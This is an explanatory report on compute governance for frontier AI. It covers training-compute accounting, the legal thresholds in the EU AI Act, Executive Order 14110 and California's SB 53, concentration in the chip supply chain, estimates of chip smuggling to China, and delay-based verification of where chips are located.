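# Compute governance and enforceable standards for AI development

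## What governing compute means

Compute governance is the use of control over AI chips and data centres to monitor, limit or stop the training and use of advanced AI models. "Compute" is short for computing power. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires, and the companies that make the most capable models run tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips together. Governments already subsidise chip factories, restrict chip exports to rival countries and attach legal duties to models above a certain size. Hardware is a practical target because officials can find and count machines and order their owners to switch them off, while software and ideas are much harder to control.

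### How developers train and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training sets these weights. A language model in training receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Developers repeat this step over billions or trillions of examples.

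A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single chip at that speed would need about 25,000 years. This example is similar in scale to the largest training run publicly known in mid-2026, that of xAI's Grok 4, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

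To finish in months, the developer divides the work among many chips. Each chip processes a share of the data or holds a slice of the network, and the chips must regularly combine their results before continuing. A slow connection leaves expensive chips idle, so developers pack them into one building or campus with very fast cabling between them.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns general patterns from a huge and varied body of data. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or replies that people prefer. It uses less compute than pre-training but has contributed a growing share of recent gains in capability.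 Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute at this stage as well.

One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips for inference, but serving a billion users takes an enormous number of copies. Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments, and less went to final training runs. A large data centre is therefore evidence that someone could train a frontier model there, but only weak evidence that anyone is doing so.

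Frontier training needs ever larger sites because training runs have grown much faster than chips have improved. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computation a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. At those rates, training compute quadruples each year, and cheaper computation accounts for a factor of 1.4 at most. The remaining growth, roughly threefold a year, has to come from spending more on chips. Developers spend more because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly along a power law as compute, data and model size grow. Scaling laws predict less reliably whether a model will be able to do a particular task, which weakens compute as a measure of danger.

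The largest AI computing sites have grown quickly. In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues used a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw a little over 25 megawatts, as their example of an AI supercomputer. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that by November 2026 the largest site on record, which Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Bengio and colleagues note that many projects now depend less on central facilities, because developers can spread training across separate sites or train a small model cheaply on the outputs of a large one. Even so, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, on Epoch AI's count.

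### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues make the general case for governing AI through its hardware. They rate compute, the other inputs to a model, and the finished model on four properties, as follows.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
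| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the judgements of the authors, and the evidence since 2024 supports some of them better than others.

Compute is detectable because a large data centre needs permits, a grid connection and a cooling plant that is visible in satellite images, whereas a dataset or an algorithm fits on a disk. Researchers with no legal powers can find many of the sites. By September 2026, Epoch AI's tracker *AI data centers*, which is built from satellite and permit data, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and even for known sites, power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator could put a data centre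 underground or inside another industrial plant, and that locating a building does not reveal what its chips are computing.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A compute provider (a company that rents out AI chips) can cut off a customer, and a chip running one job has no capacity left for another. Data and algorithms can stay secret for a while, but once they are public, anyone can easily copy them, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model is just as hard to recall once its developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them.

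This difference is also the reason to intervene during training. Most product regulation covers sale and use, but Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment alone would not protect against the most severe risks from AI. They argue that a single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that regulators could not realistically find every use of it. Some harms would also spread far beyond the place of use, as when someone obtains a design for a pathogen and passes it on. The argument is sound for models that take a lot of compute to train, but it is much weaker for specialised models that take little. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, as Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Controls strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would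 also catch many harmless ones.

Quantifiability is the simplest of the four. Chips can be counted and their speeds measured, so a regulator who knows what a site contains can calculate the largest training run it could complete in a given time, as in the example above. The skill of a research team can't be measured this way. Comparisons between different chips are still approximate. Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents" using their top speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, but warns that real performance depends on the job. Measuring how much compute went into a particular model is a separate task, for which Sastry and colleagues found no fully standardised method.

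### The supply chain

Concentration reinforces the other properties, since a product that only a few companies can make is easier to count and withhold. The supply chain begins with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are required to make high-end AI chips. These machines imprint the pattern of the chip on extremely thin silicon wafers (Fortune, 2024). Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported in 2026 that the Dutch company ASML was still the only company able to make them.

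Nvidia dominates the next step, chip design. Fortune credited it with more than 90% of the chips used for AI development in 2024. That figure may overstate its position now, because large cloud companies also design chips for themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that runs on its own TPU chips. But Nvidia and Google both depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC to fabricate their processors, so manufacturing has remained concentrated so far even as more companies design chips.

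A finished AI chip also contains high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply it. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component the four leading US designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, consume. They took only about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and personal computers use the same production lines. They took roughly 80 to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging once its capacity had expanded in 2025, and nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of that year. Memory and packaging are therefore probably better indicators than wafers of how many AI chips the world is making.

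The data centres are at the far end of the chain. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from other companies.

Concentrated production gives good control over chips that have not yet been made, but less over those that already exist. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold. A rival supply chain is also beginning in China, where Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia on its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

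### What governments could do with it

Sastry and colleagues group the possible uses of compute in governing AI under visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is knowing who is building and running advanced AI. Until 2023 the US government typically heard of a new frontier model when its developer announced it. If compute providers had to report customers who rent enough chips to train such a model, officials could learn of it during training.

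Allocation means changing who gets compute, and for what. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US pilot programme that offers researchers publicly owned computing. A government could direct such capacity to public health, for instance, or to defences against the misuse of AI.

Enforcement covers preventing violations of a rule and responding to them. One proposal is a chip that communicates at full speed with a small, fixed group of chips but only slowly with any others. Its owner could run ordinary jobs but could not efficiently link thousands of these chips for a frontier training run. No such chip existed when Sastry and colleagues described the idea, and they call this class of hardware controls highly speculative. Reporting is much closer to being practical, since compute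 providers already record each customer's chip-hours for billing.

The same authors describe the dangers of their proposals at length. Monitoring computation can expose private information and trade secrets, and a government or company with the power to withhold compute could abuse it. The authors recommend leaving consumer hardware and small-scale computing out of any such rules. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which the rules would affect, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues themselves say that suspicion for this reason is healthy.

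### Levers and standards

Whoever controls compute decides whether someone can train or deploy a model, and a standard specifies what that person must do to get permission. Here, a standard means a written requirement with a test method and a criterion for passing.

Compute governance and standards are easy to confuse because most proposals contain some of each. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a developer planning a large deployment should have to submit the results of an audit before a compute provider grants access to the chips. Granting or refusing access is compute governance. A standard would have to specify what the auditor tests for, by what method, and which result counts as a pass, and the proposal leaves these questions open. Better hardware would not answer them. As they write in a footnote, "There is no mechanism that differentiates 'good AI' from 'bad AI.'" A chip can be made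 to refuse a job above a certain size, but someone still has to decide which jobs it should refuse.

Their most drastic idea, a "compute reserve", would also need standards. One or more governments would buy most or all cutting-edge AI chips at market price and release them in stages, perhaps after a review every six months. At each review, officials would need grounds for releasing all, half or none of the chips on order. Under the proposal, the reserve might publish safety measures for developers to meet before the next release. Those measures would in effect be standards, and without them the reserve's decisions would be arbitrary.

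Without a lever such as control over compute, governments can still enforce a standard through ordinary law, such as fines and lawsuits. These mostly come after the harm, and they work poorly when the developer is beyond the reach of the courts or the harm is too large for anyone to compensate. Whether governments need to develop levers and standards in parallel depends on how far along each is.

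There is reason to be cautious about what compute controls can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main policies invoking hardware controls assume the controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it. Some steps also depend on others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that inspectors often have to know where chips are before they can verify anything else about them. We therefore need to find out what compute controls can do today, with existing chips and data centres, and what they should enforce.

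## Deciding which training runs the rules cover

Most rules on advanced AI apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute at which legal duties begin. To apply such a rule, someone has to work out how much compute a training run uses. A developer can calculate this from the model's design or from the hardware, and for a simple run the two results should roughly agree.

### Counting the operations

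The calculation from the design uses parameters and tokens. Parameters are the weights, plus a few other numbers that training sets. Tokens are the short pieces, often a word or part of a word, into which developers cut text. To process one token, a standard language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then takes about four more per parameter to work out how each weight contributed to the error. This gives a rule of thumb:

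Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute in FLOP is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the formula counts only the parameters active for each token.

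The calculation from hardware is the one already used for the run on 100,000 chips, with sustained speed split into peak speed and utilisation:

Training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose the developer has 16,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and achieves 40% utilisation. Together the chips sustain 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 5.6 million seconds, or about 65 days.

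The two methods need different evidence. Only the developer reliably knows the parameters and tokens, and many developers keep them secret. A compute provider knows the number of chips and the dates, but has to estimate utilisation. In the example, 30% utilisation would give 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 50% would give 4.5 × 10²⁵. Even at 100%, the chips could do at most 9 × 10²⁵ in 65 days, so an outsider who knew nothing about the model could be sure that the run stayed under 10²⁶. The outsider would need to know the number format, though, because an H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

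Researchers who have neither kind of evidence sometimes work backwards from test scores. Epoch AI fits a curve relating training compute to benchmark results for models whose compute is public, then uses it to estimate compute for the others. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put the model above the European Union's threshold. Estimates this rough are good enough for studying trends, but not for deciding whether a company has broken the law. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies already know their own figures and could publish them straight away.

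### The thresholds in law

The European Union has the lowest of the main thresholds. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, among other duties listed in The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

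In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes it as the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

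| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁶ |
| Unit | Floating-point operations | Integer or floating-point operations | Integer or floating-point operations |
| Consequence | Presumption of systemic risk | Reports to the federal government | "Frontier model" status, with more duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
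| Status | In force | Revoked January 2025 | In force since January 2026 |

The cluster in the worked example would pass the European threshold after 18 days and the American one after about 181 days.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models exceed each figure. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. The number has probably grown considerably since. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the European threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

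Far fewer models are known to exceed 10²⁶. The first in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Grok 4 followed. Epoch AI also put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, but labelled the estimate speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

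That projection assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold each year and that the leading developers would stay close behind. A statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in December 2026 casts doubt on the second assumption. He said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many of them far less. They included models that had advanced the frontier of capability, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, notes that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, a threshold of 10²⁶ evidently misses some of the most capable models.

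France and Germany have pushed to raise the European threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also support a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ with periodic reviews, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, and it made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to an update.

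The case for raising the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is that it covers models now far behind the frontier, such as the original GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. But raising it to 10²⁶ would also remove the presumption from most of the Claude models released in 2026. No single threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would exclude the old models and keep the new ones, because developers now get much more capability from the same compute.

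A threshold could instead move with the frontier, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. That would keep the number of covered models manageable. In Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, 235 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 11 that year are within a factor of ten of the largest. But one company's oversized run would raise the threshold for everyone else. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would already be about 5 × 10²⁵, and a developer that used its compute more efficiently could fall below it.

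### What goes into the count

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and everything done afterwards. If the rules don't define training compute, each developer can choose the definition most convenient for it.

By the formula above, pre-training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. But some of those tokens, say 2 trillion, might be synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if the other model has a trillion parameters, writing the data takes 2 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹² = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including this brings the total to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model over the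 threshold.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to count all the compute that goes into improving a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 names fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not synthetic data. A company could therefore arrive at different totals for the same model under the two laws.

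Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, used to add little to the compute used in training. Generating each attempt and then training on it takes about eight operations per parameter per token in total. For the 100-billion-parameter model, a trillion tokens of attempts would add 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of pre-training. Ten trillion would add 8 × 10²⁴ and nearly double the total. As developers shift more effort to this stage, a count of pre-training compute alone becomes less informative.

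Distillation, which uses relatively little compute to train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", is harder to deal with. A rule that covers synthetic data counts the compute used to generate those outputs, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher. Adding the teacher's whole training run to the student's total would be too broad, since a class project that used a few thousand answers from a public chatbot would then count as frontier development. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a middle course by covering a model distilled from a frontier model only if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

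Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos study such gaps in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using heavy compute at inference can each preserve or raise a model's capabilities while reducing the training compute that a regulator sees. Inference compute is the hardest to count because it is used after training and depends on how someone uses the model, so a count of training operations can't include it.

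A wider definition is not always better, however. Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that accounting rules should leave little room for gaming without discouraging safety work. If compute used to test for dangerous behaviour counted towards the threshold, a company close to it would have a reason to test less. Failed experiments raise a similar problem because they use a great deal of compute and teach the developer something, but do not form part of any particular model.

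The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 settle some of these questions. Developers may use either of the formulas above, and their estimates should be accurate to within 30%. That tolerance is reasonable for a model at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would be over the threshold even with a 30% error, but it leaves doubt about whether a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ is over the threshold.

### Models built on other models

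Many companies start from a model that someone else has trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it, more than the threshold for a model trained from scratch, and normally take on no duties of its own. The proportional rule protects the many small companies that adapt models lightly, but it also lets a modifier use more compute without scrutiny when the original model is larger.

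California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount. Fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a distinct model with its own obligations, and anything less would have produced only a "derivative". SB 53 counts both the original training run and later modifications, but its duties apply only to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. This sensibly exempts a university that fine-tunes a giant open model, but it also appears to leave a gap. If one company trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another continued the training with 8 × 10²⁵ more, the result would be a frontier model, but neither company would count as a frontier developer.

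How a rule treats variants also changes how many models a regulator has to deal with. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. But R1 is the reasoning model of the pair, so it may well need its own assessment. A rule that counted every variant separately would produce far higher numbers than the forecasts above.

### Who reports, and when

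Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which is an advantage over most other measures. The EU makes use of this by requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Its guidelines also expect an estimate before a large pre-training run begins. Executive Order 14110 also covered both planned and finished runs.

If duties begin only at release, regulators may learn of a model months after its developer starts using it. 机器之心 reports that charts Anthropic published in December 2026 include unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Someone could steal a model's weights, or its developer could use it to build a successor, before any customer has access.

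Developers are the obvious party to report because they have all the figures, but they also have an interest in staying below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has had an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report, or of finding runs that they fail to declare. The executive order partly provided a second source by requiring reports from owners of very large clusters, defined as those with a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and fast internal networking. Reaching that peak takes 100,000 of the chips in the worked example, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Officials could have compared the two sets of reports and asked about any large cluster with no declared training run.

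### Compute as a proxy for risk

Counting training compute more accurately would not make it a better measure of danger. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning and extra compute at inference all raise capability with little additional training compute, so a fixed threshold covers the wrong models after a few years. She recommended thresholds that adjust over time and a risk index that combines several measures instead of relying on one.

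Some later evidence, including Anthropic's disclosure, supports her. Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Capabilities can also appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and scores jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. That explanation makes little difference to a regulator, because a nearly correct answer is often useless to the person asking, and a correct one may be dangerous.

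Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and that regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. They see the threshold as a first filter that picks out models for notification and testing, with the test results determining what happens next. Compute suits this purpose because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position, calling the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It adds that the rules would not cover universities and small companies, because large training runs are too expensive for them.

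The filter argument answers half of Hooker's criticism well, because a developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has only the modest burden of running some tests and showing the regulator the results. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and no later step corrects the mistake. The argument therefore supports a low threshold with light initial duties, and it counts against raising the European figure to 10²⁶ merely because too many models exceed 10²⁵. It also depends on regulators updating the threshold. The Commission has had the power to do this from the start but has been slow to use it, which supports Hooker's criticism.

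The AI Act partly addresses models that the threshold misses. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on other criteria or after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone has to notice the model first.

### Triggers based on capability, users or developer size

The most direct alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. A law could apply to any model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon, however little compute its training used. But nobody can test a model before it exists. The results also depend on the testers' skill and, if the developer runs the tests, on how hard it looks for dangerous capabilities. Capability is therefore a better basis for later decisions about a model than for the initial choice of which training runs to cover.

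Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pre-training loss, a measure that lies between compute and capability. It is a model's error in predicting text at the end of pre-training. Each company would commit not to go below a certain loss until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data that a count of operations misses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures in reply. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so two models with equal loss can differ greatly in what they can do. The proposal is also voluntary, and a law that adopted it would have to specify a common body of text on which to measure loss.

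The number of users indicates how far a fault or bias could spread. The AI Act includes it among the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk, and presumes that a model has a high market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a developer has no users until it releases the model, and a single user could cause some of the gravest harms. User numbers are therefore a better trigger for consumer protection rules than for rules on catastrophic misuse.

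A rule can also apply to developers according to their size. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting a company's spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. A company can't avoid such a rule by splitting a training run or distilling a model, and the rule also covers experiments and internal models that a count of each model's training compute leaves out. California uses revenue as a trigger for its heavier duties, but this is a weaker choice because a well-funded laboratory with no product may have no revenue. Any trigger based on size will miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply.

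California may come to rely less on its threshold. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A universal baseline would cover dangerous models that fall just below the threshold. It would also cover thousands of companies that pose no serious risk, so the state would still have to decide which companies to inspect first.

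## Knowing where the chips are

A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required owners of very large clusters to report them to the US government. A single report soon goes out of date because owners add, sell and move chips. To keep track, a regulator would need a chip registry, a database that records each AI chip's serial number, its current owner, the site where the owner intends to run it, and every resale or move since it left the factory. Officials could then add up the chips at a site, work out the largest training run they could support, and ask what happened to any missing chips.

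Resales make such a registry hard to maintain. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may belong to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. To capture these transfers, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports or re-exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership.

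Even incomplete records can reveal gaps worth investigating. Megaspeed, a Singaporean compute provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 onwards, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment site by site, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, which leaves some 50,000 unaccounted for. The gap does not prove that chips were smuggled, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were.

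A registry contains only what owners declare, so someone still has to check that the chips are where their owners say they are. Location verification means any method of confirming where a chip is. Most work on it so far has aimed to enforce US export controls.

### Export controls and smuggling

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and a year later it tightened and widened the restrictions. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into tiers. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, it barred China and others in the lowest tier from buying advanced chips. A company in a middle-tier country could buy up to 1,700 chips of the H100's class each year without a licence. One way to buy more was through a special authorisation for buyers who could verify that their chips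 had stayed in the country. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security named a check based on signal delay as one acceptable method of verifying location. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

Policy towards China has changed direction several times since. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. The US government now also allows sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American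 chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese users from reaching restricted chips remotely through data centres in other countries.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. The number of chips smuggled is much less certain. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not name its source. The source may be one of three public estimates, given below with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

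| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | Computing power in H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, for CNAS | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

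Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 is the most likely source of the quoted number because it is a count of physical chips. Zakaria's figure of 452,000 is closer to the quoted number, but it measures computing power.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First it added up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, allowed for false allegations, and scaled the result up to account for undetected cases. Then it estimated sales inside China from the number of known vendors and the volume each handled. The methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although they draw on some of the same cases.

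Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. The known allegations cover about 157,000 chips, and two cases account for more than 80% of these. The true total is about 200,000 chips if investigators have found 80% of all diversion, and about 1.6 million if they have found 10%. Epoch AI treats detection rates across this range as plausible and uses a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate of 450,000 is therefore a reasonable central guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

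Researchers can document only a small part of this trade at the level of individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a US research organisation that works from trade and corporate records, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At $25,000 a chip, 466,000 chips would cost nearly $12 billion. If Epoch AI's median is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, and a system that recorded only legal sales would miss them.

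### Measuring distance by delay

To locate chips, researchers have concentrated on ping-based location verification, which times a message to the chip and back, rather than on satellite positioning. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and that an operator can fake them.

1. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
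2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds internally, and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to the chip with that serial number.
4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The conversion in the last step is:

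Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

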